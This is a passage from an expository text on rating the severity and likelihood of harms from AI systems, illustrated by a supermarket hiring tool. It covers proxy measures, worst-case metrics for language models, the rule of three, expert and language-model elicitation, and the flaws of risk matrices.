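| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Liberty and security | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The effort of remediation is 2 in every row, so it lowers all the scores, the highest ones most, without changing their order. An interference with dignity that scores 10 for intensity averages 6 because the assessor thinks it would be easy to put right. A mild interference with an intensity of 2 would also average 6 if putting it right took an effort of 10. The average therefore lets ease of repair compensate for intensity. This is plausible for a wrongly refused loan that the bank can grant the next day, but much less so for dignity, since granting the loan doesn't undo the humiliation of the refusal. Averaging also assumes that the steps on both scales are equally large, which an ordinal scale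 does not guarantee.

One advantage of the numbers over a bare "medium" is that a reader who thinks 2 is far too low for dignity can see where she disagrees and what difference a higher number would make.

### Proxy measures and construct validity

An assessor can also measure something observable as a proxy for the harm. For unfair treatment, a common proxy is the disparate impact ratio, which compares how often two groups get a good outcome. Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply for a job, and a hiring tool puts 8 of the women and 12 of the men in its top twenty. The rates are 16 and 24 percent, so the ratio is about 0.67. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 signals a problem. If the provider adjusts the tool so that 9 women and 11 men reach the top twenty, the ratio rises to about 0.82 and the tool passes.

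The tool can pass and still treat women unfairly. It may have replaced a former carer with another woman who has no career gap, while still ranking every carer near the bottom. The ratio also doesn't reflect how much an interview meant to the people who missed one. An applicant with three other interviews that week counts the same as one who has been out of work for a year.

This is a question of construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent. A measure can be perfectly repeatable and still have low construct validity. Anyone who calculates the ratio from the same list will get 0.82, even if that number is a poor measure of fair treatment.

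Measures of toxic language have similar gaps. The HONEST score, for example, is the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. A tester using a list of offensive words may count a slur in a history lesson and miss a polite sentence advising women to leave management to men. Even a perfect count of offensive sentences would not show who read them or what effect they had.

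In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) examined how far this problem extends. They searched the computing literature for measures of eleven ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and dignity, and found 791 measures in 257 papers. They recorded which part of an AI system each measure assesses and which hazard and harm it points to. Their framework comes from safety engineering, where a criterion is the limit beyond which a measurement signals a hazard. In the hiring example, the ratio is the measure, 0.8 is the criterion, an uneven shortlist is the hazard, and a missed interview is the harm.

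The review found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its output, to a harm that users later experienced. Only 213 of the measures, about 27 percent, came with an explicit criterion, so an assessor using any of the others would have to decide which values are worrying. Most of the stated criteria concerned fairness, and few papers discussed where to set the limit.

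Coverage was also uneven. Fairness accounted for 46 percent of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together for about 90 percent. Dignity, autonomy and the five other principles shared the rest. The measures of dignity and autonomy all assessed how people interact with a system's output. One is a questionnaire on whether people feel a system treats them as less than fully human. Such answers reflect the harm more directly than a ratio does, but Rismani and colleagues often found it hard to tell which harms such answers indicated.

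Most measurements also covered a single moment, although a few studies tracked energy use or emissions over time. None of the papers discussed how to use its measure for long-term monitoring. A team that checks the hiring tool only once, before launch, could miss both the carer's tenth rejection and the gradual worsening of the harm as new data repeats the old pattern.

The review's database search covered papers up to August 2023, before much of the work on testing chatbots, and measures may have improved since. Another team might also have classified some measures differently. Still, the missing link between measurement and experienced harm is a serious gap, because severity is a property of the harm. A proxy can help the assessor detect a hazard and check whether a change to the system reduces it, but she still needs evidence from the people affected to rate the severity of the resulting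 harm.

### Averages and worst cases

An average can hide severe harm to a few people, the ones an ethical assessment most needs to protect. Suppose two hiring tools each affect 100 applicants and the assessor has a numerical scale of harm. The first tool does 1 point of harm to every applicant, and the second does 20 points to each of only five applicants. Both average 1 point per applicant. If the assessor instead averages only the worst-affected 5 percent, the first tool scores 1 and the second scores 20.

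Financial analysts judge how bad an investor's losses could be by averaging the losses in the worst cases, a measure known as conditional value at risk. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied this measure to eleven large language models. Each model answered the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, many of them designed to provoke biased answers. Three language models then rated every answer, without being told which model had written it, for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, meaning factual or reasoning errors and misplaced certainty. The study converted these ratings to scores between 0 and 1.

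They combined the three judges' scores with a formula that leans towards the harshest judge. If two judges give an answer 0.1 for bias and the third gives it 0.7, the combined score is about 0.5, whereas a plain average would be 0.3. They then merged the four kinds of harm into one figure for each answer. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents an error when a score reaches 1, the formula is:

L = −ln(1 − B) − ln(1 − F) − ln(1 − E) − ln(1 − K)

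B, F, E and K are the scores for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is zero when the score is zero and grows very fast as the score approaches 1, so one extreme failure counts for more than several moderate ones with the same average score. For example, an answer with 0.3 on all four gets an L of about 1.43, while an answer with 0.9 for bias and 0.1 on the other three gets about 2.62.

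Finally, Abhishek and colleagues calculated each model's mean L over all the prompts and over the worst 5 percent, or about 45 prompts. The results for six of the eleven models follow.

| Model | Mean over all prompts | Mean over the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
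| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Abhishek and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. Among the eleven models, those with nearly equal means also have fairly similar worst cases. The highest mean is almost fourteen times the lowest, while the highest worst-case figure is only about five times the lowest. The two rankings are identical except that the adjacent Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, so a buyer who looked only at averages would have made nearly the same choice of model.

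On average, epistemic unreliability scored highest for all eleven models, but in the worst 5 percent of cases for each kind of harm, bias scored highest for nine of them. A developer who looked only at averages might work on factual errors and neglect a smaller number of severely biased answers. This comparison assumes that a given score means the same for bias as for factual errors, and Abhishek and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge how important different harms really are.

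The paper presents the scores as a way to compare models under one fixed test, not to estimate real-world harm. The ratings weren't checked against human judgements, and two of the three judges were also among the models tested. Converting the ratings into scores required treating the steps between ratings as equal. A model could also get a low score by refusing to answer. Differences between prompts explained about 26 percent of the variation in L, while differences between models explained 14 percent. Another set of prompts, especially one that was less English-speaking and Western, could have produced different worst cases.

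For the hiring tool, it would make more sense to look at the worst-affected 5 percent of applicants than at the worst 5 percent of test prompts. The assessor might find that almost all of these applicants are former carers or people with foreign qualifications. Using a worst-case statistic keeps severe harms from being hidden in an average, but she still has to rate how badly the tool affects each applicant before she can pick out the worst affected.

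### Whether rights can be measured at all

Some legal scholars argue that rating the severity of rights violations is a mistake. They see rights as moral boundaries around a person's dignity. Someone either crosses such a boundary without justification or does not, and crossing it is always a serious wrong. Labelling a violation "low severity" therefore suggests that some violations hardly matter. Assessors may also start to notice only what they can count, and so overlook violations that cause no economic, physical or mental damage.

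Malgieri and Santos share the concern about damage, but argue that interferences with rights "can and should be measured". They define an interference as anything that affects what a right protects, whether slightly or severely. A violation is an interference that a court finds unacceptable, and it has no degrees. In their example, staring at someone in a crowd interferes a little with her private life. Filming her there is worse, followed by filming her through her living-room window and then filming her in the toilet. Most people would agree on this order, even if they disagreed about where violations begin.

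European judges already rank interferences in this way when testing whether a measure is proportionate. In a 2020 case on the retention of communications data, the Court of Justice referred to "measuring the seriousness of the interference". Two of the other judgments that Malgieri and Santos cite illustrate this ranking. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that only the fight against serious crime could justify a law requiring companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police wanted only to identify the owners of SIM cards used in a stolen phone, which the Court considered a less serious interference and allowed for ordinary crime.

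Malgieri and Santos note that even scholars who doubt that rights can be measured recognise a difference between reading one private letter and reading five years of someone's diaries. They also discuss an alternative proposal, which is to forbid clear violations and assess risk only where it is uncertain whether something would be a violation. They reply that this leaves the assessor without concrete criteria, because she would have to judge how closely each new case resembles a clear violation.

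Courts rank interferences with rights by seriousness, which is a good answer to the claim that rights allow no degrees but much weaker support for a severity score in a company's assessment. Judges do this in a particular case, after hearing both sides, and must give reasons that a higher court may be able to review. An assessor rates interferences in advance, often for the organisation that wants to use the system. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that an observer could derive an overall ranking from many judgments, since a court that ranks A above B in one case and B above C in another has implicitly ranked all three. But the facts differ from case to case, and the ranking would still not show how much more serious A is than C.

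Judges also don't weigh every harm against its benefits. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, allows no exceptions to its bans on torture and slavery. Gasiola and colleagues argue that an interference with the core of a right always outweighs the purpose of an AI system. The assessor therefore needs to ask whether the system interferes with the core of a right before she uses any scale. If the hiring tool marks applicants down because of their ethnic background, the chain should stop it, even if the consequences for each applicant would rate as low.

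### Wrongs that no severity scale captures

The legal parameters in Malgieri and Santos's catalogue cover some wrongs that have no consequences. An assessor can rate discrimination against an applicant as severe even if the applicant would have missed the shortlist anyway, because the law forbids it regardless of the outcome. Other wrongs cannot be rated on any scale of this kind.

One harm that resists measurement is the exposure to arbitrary power that Douglas and colleagues call domination. Suppose a supermarket chain screens applicants with an AI tool and could change the tool's criteria at any time without telling anyone or giving reasons. Even if it never does, applicants depend on its goodwill. A severity scale rates events, such as an unfair rejection or a theft, but in this case there may never be an event to rate. The assessor can describe the problem in words and ask who could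 stop the chain from changing the criteria, but rating the harm "low" or "medium" would add nothing to that description.

Malgieri and Santos also leave out intention, because they think it matters for the punishment and not for the severity of the interference. That is reasonable for a parameter that measures what happens to people's rights. But suppose one provider carelessly builds a tool that marks down older applicants, and another does so deliberately because its customers prefer young staff. Both groups of applicants lose the same number of interviews, but the second provider has also insulted the people it excluded, and most of them would probably consider deliberate exclusion the worse wrong.

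Some losses of autonomy change the affected person's own judgement, which an assessor would want to consult. A careers chatbot might steer a young woman away from engineering for several years, until she no longer wants to be an engineer. If an assessor then asked her about it, she would report no loss and might even thank the chatbot, though her younger self would have been appalled. The assessor has no neutral way to choose between the two views, and averaging them would represent neither.

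## Estimating how likely a harm is

Unlike severity, likelihood has a natural scale, from 0 to 1. But an assessor can rate the same hiring tool near 0 or near 1, depending on what they count.

### The event, the population and the period

Suppose the tool misreads 1 in 10,000 uploaded résumés and gives those applicants a very low score. For any one application, the probability of this error is 0.01 percent. The supermarket chain receives 10,000 applications a year, so the tool scores 20,000 in two years. The chance of at least one error in that time is:

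1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.86

The assessor can therefore truthfully report the likelihood as either 0.01 percent or 86 percent, and the choice between them could change the tool's risk level on Novelli and colleagues' grid. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may do very little damage to a user's mental health but thousands may do a lot.

The error rate also depends on the population over which it is measured. If all the misread résumés belong to former carers, who send a tenth of the applications, the rate for former carers is 1 in 1,000, ten times the overall rate. A former carer who applies for ten vacancies then has about a 1 percent chance of having a résumé misread at least once.

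The 86 percent figure also assumes that errors occur independently. If they instead come from occasional faulty updates that each ruin 20 applications, the average can still be 1 in 10,000, but the chance of any error in two years falls to about 10 percent.

Published figures don't always make clear which event they count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's published document on its early model Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2 percent) produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the chance that a single response is harmful, which is what matters to a user.

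### When nobody has observed the harm

Now suppose the provider tests the tool on 3,000 résumés and finds no errors. Dividing 0 by 3,000 gives an estimated rate of zero, but a tool with a low error rate could easily pass the same test. If the true rate is p, the chance of n results without an error is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

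(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a harm has not occurred in n trials, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate at about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication. It works well for more than about 30 cases. For 3,000 trials without the harm, it gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent. *R-BED* (2026) reports that, by the exact formula, 29 such trials are enough to put the rate below 10 percent with the same confidence, 299 below 1 percent, and 2,995 below 0.1 percent.

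Kaur calculates how often a system that does cause harm would pass a test without showing any. These are some of the results.

| True rate of harm | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 items. If a test of that size finds no instances of a harm, that is good evidence that the harm occurs in fewer than 1 of 100 cases, but almost no evidence that it occurs in fewer than 1 of 10,000.

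These calculations require independent tests that resemble real use. If the provider produced its 3,000 résumés by writing 120 and making 25 variants of each, an error on one variant would make errors on the others more likely. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between variants, a standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4, leaving the equivalent of about 880 independent résumés and an upper bound of roughly 0.34 percent. Realistic test cases are just as important. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A provider that tests only neatly formatted résumés, even a large number of them, learns little about how the system handles files that applicants upload from their phones.

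The chain may also fail to notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects, how many patients it followed and for how long. Suppose the chain turns down 3,000 applicants and receives no complaints. The rule of three puts the rate of complaints below 0.1 percent. If only 1 in 100 unfairly rejected applicants would complain, the rate of unfair rejection could still be as high as 10 percent. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

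An assessor usually has a list of harms that nobody has observed, and a 95 percent bound for each doesn't give her 95 percent confidence that all the bounds hold. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this problem. A simple, cautious solution is to divide the 5 percent chance of being wrong among the harms. With twenty harms and 3,000 clean cases, the bound for each rises from 0.1 to about 0.2 percent.

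### Using what is already known

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian analysis also uses what the assessor knew before the test. It expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the results. For rates, statisticians often use a beta distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*, which is equivalent to having already seen *a* harms in *a* + *b* cases. After *n* further cases without harm, the mean of the updated distribution is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*).

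*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how prior expectations can change a risk estimate when no harm has been observed. Its example is a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for the new agent, twelve times the old rate. But suppose doctors expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and were 95 percent sure that its rate was below 0.75 percent. After the 167 patients, their average estimate falls to 0.022 percent and their upper bound to 0.11 percent.

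Someone who wants to avoid such judgements can choose a prior meant to express no opinion. Winkler and colleagues show that several commonly used priors of this kind give very different results when nobody has observed the event. For the 167 patients, the upper bound ranges from almost zero to 1.8 percent, depending on the prior. These priors are also unrealistic because they assign equal probability to reaction rates above and below 50 percent.

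A prior for the hiring tool could come from an audit of similar software. If the audit found 1 misread résumé in 1,000 and the assessor gives it full weight, 3,000 further résumés without an error bring her average estimate to 1 in 4,000, or 0.025 percent. There may be no such audit for unfair rejection, in which case her prior will be mostly opinion. She should then at least try several priors and report how much her estimate changes.

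### Central and cautious estimates

The assessor now has two reasonable figures for misread résumés, a central estimate of 0.025 percent and a cautious upper bound of 0.1 percent based on the test alone. The central estimate is better for predicting how many applicants the tool will affect, here about 2.5 a year, while the upper bound is better for deciding whether the chain knows enough to go ahead. Using the upper bound also gives providers a reason to test more, because it falls as the number of clean results grows. A provider that counts unobserved harms as zero gets its best result by hardly testing at all.

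How cautious to be depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a system is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. If the regulator considers approving a system with the higher rate 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying one with the lower rate, it should ask for about 9,200 tests with no harm found.

A cautious estimate can make a risk look smaller when it feeds into another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate is at most 0.023 percent. With that cautious figure, and a disorder that affects 1 in 250,000 babies, Casey's chance of having the disorder is below 2 percent. With a central estimate of the false-positive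 rate, it is about 5 percent, so overestimating the test's error rate makes the danger to the child look smaller. Similarly, if the supermarket chain had an automatic alarm for biased rankings, an assessor who cautiously assumed many false alarms would be more likely to dismiss a real one.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid rather than conservative and report the whole range of plausible rates with their probabilities. Gasiola and colleagues similarly favour requiring assessors to give estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder for them to pick the one that suits them.

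### Asking experts

Where data are missing, most organisations ask their own staff how likely a harm is. According to *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026), optimism tends to make teams underestimate the chance of failure, and they also have an incentive to rate it low because a high rating may delay their project or cost them money. They also tend to anchor on the first number they hear, so later estimates stay too close to it. Murphy and Matthews would replace the question "How likely is a bias incident?" with questions about observable facts, such as whether anyone has tested for bias and whether this is a new kind of use. Such questions make it harder to overlook a warning sign, but adding up the answers produces a score rather than a probability.

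Structured expert elicitation gets probabilities from people while limiting these biases. One widely used procedure is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested it on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. For the hiring tool, it might work as follows.

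A facilitator brings together a varied group, perhaps including recruiters, engineers and former carers, and asks them a precise question: of the next 10,000 applications, what percentage will the tool leave out of the top twenty even though a careful reader would have shortlisted them? Each person studies the evidence and privately gives four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Earlier research found that asking for all four reduces overconfidence.

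The facilitator then converts everyone's range to the same confidence level, usually 80 percent. If an engineer's best guess is 2 percent and she is 60 percent confident that the true value lies between 1 and 4 percent, the facilitator widens her range by a third on each side of the best guess, to between 0.7 and 4.7 percent. The group sees all the estimates without names and discusses why they differ, since someone may have misunderstood the question or know of evidence that the others missed. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these. Hemming and colleagues used the mean. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the median for its first-round summary, to limit the influence of outliers, and does not require the experts to agree.

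In the reef study, 76 people in eight groups estimated quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as the density of starfish on a particular reef. The groups' 80 percent ranges contained the true value 69 percent of the time in the first round and 77 percent in the second. Groups were usually more accurate than individuals, and neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would do well. But participants anchored on their first answers, typically changing only three of their 13 best guesses, even though about two thirds of the changes were improvements. The study had no control group, so the gains may have come from the discussion or just from a second look at the questions.

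The procedure doesn't correct for who agrees to take part. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, over three rounds. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments continued as before. A company's own team may be too optimistic, but Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers for such a survey may be unusually worried. They describe their figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

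Eliciting estimates from experts also takes weeks or months. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) needed 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, for one model of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

### Measuring calibration

The reef study measured calibration by counting how often a range contained the truth. For single probabilities, a common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the event occurred:

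ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |p_b − o_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in a bin, N is the total number of predictions, p_b is the bin's average prediction and o_b is its observed rate. Suppose an expert makes 1,000 predictions that fall into two bins. In one bin, 800 predictions average 5 percent and the event occurs 7 percent of the time. In the other, 200 predictions average 30 percent and the event occurs 20 percent of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6 percentage points.

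A forecaster can have a low ECE without being useful. If the tool treats 10 percent of applicants unfairly, someone who gives every applicant a 10 percent chance has an ECE of zero but can't tell which applicants are more likely to be treated unfairly. It is also worth checking whether predictions are higher where the event is more common, for example by calculating their correlation with the observed rates.

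### Panels of language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, February 2026) proposes replacing the experts with language models. Language models can also rate severity, but here they only estimate quantities. The method gives five copies of a model different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy makes an estimate and explains it. Another model summarises the answers without attributing them, and the copies then revise their estimates. The name comes from the Delphi method, an older form of elicitation on which the IDEA protocol is based.

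Lorenz and Fritz checked the estimates against known answers from three cybersecurity benchmarks, which record how often AI agents succeed at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents. The table gives the results for two models from 2025, with errors in percentage points.

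| Benchmark | Model | Correlation | Average error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| BountyBench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Cybench | GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Cybench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.98 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| CyberGym | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

The panels did much better than the simple rule of guessing the average of the other results, which would have produced errors of 12 to 20 points. They were worse at judging their own uncertainty, as their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Because this test used a single round of estimates, it is good evidence that the models can estimate success rates, but not that the discussion helps.

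In one case, discussion made an estimate worse. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with model panels and asked for the average ransom. According to the briefing, 30 percent of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts assumed the question was about victims who pay. Four of the five members of each model panel instead started from about $165,000, the average over all victims. The one Opus panel member that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after comparing it with the others, which were far lower. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the event precisely, every panel member started close to $550,000.

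Personas may not add much variety either. In the same study, estimates from different personas on one model differed by 2.4 points on average before the discussion and 0.5 points after it. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Running one model with five personas is therefore a poor substitute for consulting five independent experts.

The benchmark results may well not carry over to ethical harms. A benchmark records every success and failure, and the panel could see how similar agents had done. On Cybench, when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22. An assessor of the hiring tool has no list of verified rates of unfair rejection for nineteen similar tools. A panel would have to rely more on published cases, which are a skewed sample, and nobody could calculate the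 panel's ECE without knowing which rejections were unfair.

Lorenz and Fritz also asked both model panels how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, which nobody knows yet. For 2050 under strong warming, both panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two panels differed by a factor of 2.6. The human experts may be wrong too, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that accuracy on benchmarks extends to quantities with no record to check against.

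The supermarket chain could create a small record of its own by having a careful reader check a random 300 of the 8,000 applications that go unread each year. If the reader found six that deserved a place on the shortlist, that would be 2 percent, or about 160 applicants a year, with a 95 percent range of roughly 60 to 340. The chain could then compare the estimates of experts or language models with this figure, provided that a second careful reader would pick roughly the same six.

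## Combining severity and likelihood into one rating

Once an assessor has rated how bad each harm would be and how likely it is, she has to decide which harm matters most and how risky the whole system is. The AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of severity and likelihood but gives no rule for combining them. Organisations use several rules, which can produce opposite results from the same ratings.

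Suppose the supermarket chain has added safeguards to its hiring tool. The provider has retrained the tool to give less weight to career gaps, the recruiter reads a random sample of low-ranked applications, and the chain encrypts the résumés. The assessor then rates the severity and likelihood of four of the remaining risks for the coming year, using scales from 1 to 5. Each step of likelihood covers 20 percentage points, so a 1 means less than 20 percent. She also roughly estimates each probability. All the numbers are illustrative.

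| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks applicants down for their ethnic background | 5 | 1 | 1% |
| Thieves steal the résumés | 4 | 1 | 2% |
| Some capable carers still get low scores for every vacancy | 3 | 2 | 25% |
| Applicants hide their union work | 2 | 3 | 45% |

### Expected risk

The standard rule in statistics and economics multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

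R = Σ P(E) × s(E)

P(E) is the probability of harm E, and s(E) is its severity. The result is the average harm the chain could expect over many such years. Every harm counts towards it, and halving a harm's probability halves its contribution.

The formula needs actual quantities for both severity and probability, but the assessor has only ratings for severity. The table below shows the results of three ways of converting those ratings into amounts of harm, with her probabilities unchanged.

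| Harm | Severity counted as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Each step twice as bad | Each step ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.05 | 0.16 | 100 |
| Theft | 0.08 | 0.16 | 20 |
| Carers | 0.75 | 1.00 | 25 |
| Hidden union work | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Total | 1.78 | 2.22 | 149.5 |

The largest risk is hidden union work in the first column, the carers in the second and discrimination in the third. All three columns keep the order of her severity ratings.

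Gasiola and colleagues describe extreme but improbable harms as the blind spot of expected risk. For example, in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) rated infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and the Epstein-Barr virus a severity of 100. About one donor in a million had HIV, while nine in ten carried Epstein-Barr. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives 0.1 for HIV and 90 for Epstein-Barr, so the milder virus has 900 times the expected risk.

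Vatanpour and colleagues note that the most serious infections are probably rare because blood services have worked hardest to prevent them. It would therefore be a mistake for blood services to worry less about HIV. Similarly, the hiring tool's 1 percent probability of discrimination depends on the safeguards, and a chain that relaxed them because of the low score would raise that probability again.

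### Multiplying ordered ratings

Assessors who have no probabilities often multiply the severity rating by the likelihood rating, as in the UK government's workbook. Discrimination then scores 5 × 1 = 5 and hidden union work scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the common, mild harm ranks above the rare, grave one. If the assessor numbers the five steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, discrimination scores 16 × 1 = 16 and hidden union work scores 2 × 4 = 8, so the order reverses even though she has no new information about either harm.

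Both numberings are in common use, according to Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. Some organisations start at 0, which is worse because discrimination would then get a 4 for severity and a 0 for likelihood, and multiplying them would give a score of 0. The numbers on an ordinal scale are only labels. As Krisper remarks, nobody would multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", but the same operation looks reasonable once digits replace the words.

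Adding the ratings gives 6 for discrimination and 5 for hidden union work, the same order as the doubling scale. The orders match because 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are powers of two, and multiplying powers of two means adding their exponents. Adding ratings therefore makes sense if every step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. Carmakers add ratings for severity, exposure and controllability in their standard hazard analysis, and Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. An assessor of the hiring tool could build a likelihood scale like that, but she would struggle to show that each severity level is exactly twice as bad as the one below.

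Multiplying scores can rank harms in the wrong order even when the harm is easy to measure. In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-point scales, the car scores 2 for amount and 3 for frequency, giving 6, while the plane scores 4 and 1, giving 4. Yet the plane loses 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, but 52 half-litres make 26.) Measuring the oil would reveal the mistake, but the assessor of the hiring tool has nothing comparable to measure, so the same mistake could go unnoticed for years.

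### Risk matrices and Cox's criticisms

A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Each cell has a risk level, often shown in green, yellow or red, and the assessor reads off the level where the two ratings meet. This requires no arithmetic, and the designer can give any cell any level. Novelli and colleagues' scenario method uses such a grid.

The first problem described in Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique, is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. In the hiring example, a 1 percent chance and a 19 percent chance of discrimination fall in the same cell. In Vatanpour and colleagues' blood data, the "low" level covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

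Cox also shows that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher level. Krisper repeats an example in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would probably rate the first as medium and the second as high, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week. Ethical harms that are small each time but happen constantly could be underrated in the same way.

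The results can even be worse than guessing if grave hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. Suppose that severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is "medium" because one of its ratings is high, and its expected risk is 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.4 is "low" because neither rating is high, but its expected risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller expected risk than every low one.

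Vatanpour and colleagues looked for this problem in their blood data, where severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). For the twelve real infections, the matrix put the larger risks in the higher level. Errors appeared only when they added hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem is real but had limited practical effect in this case.

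Cox makes two other criticisms of risk matrices. The first is that users have to judge which category an uncertain harm belongs to, so two users may give the same pair of risks opposite ratings. The second is that the levels are a poor guide to spending. The chain can't tell from a red cell how much a second reader would cost or how many unfair rejections that reader would prevent.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains how Cox tried to find which matrices are at least roughly consistent with expected risk. He sets three conditions. Every risk in the top level must be larger than every risk in the bottom level. A small increase in severity and likelihood must not move a risk straight from the bottom level to the top. Equal risks should get equal levels, as far as a grid allows. In a three-by-three matrix with three levels,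 only one arrangement meets all three conditions, and it rates a risk "high" only when severity and likelihood both have the highest rating.

In larger matrices, too, every cell in the lowest likelihood row must have the lowest risk level. That row includes probabilities close to zero, and multiplying them by even the greatest severity gives a risk close to zero. A matrix that meets Cox's conditions must therefore rate discrimination by the hiring tool as low, simply because its likelihood is 1.

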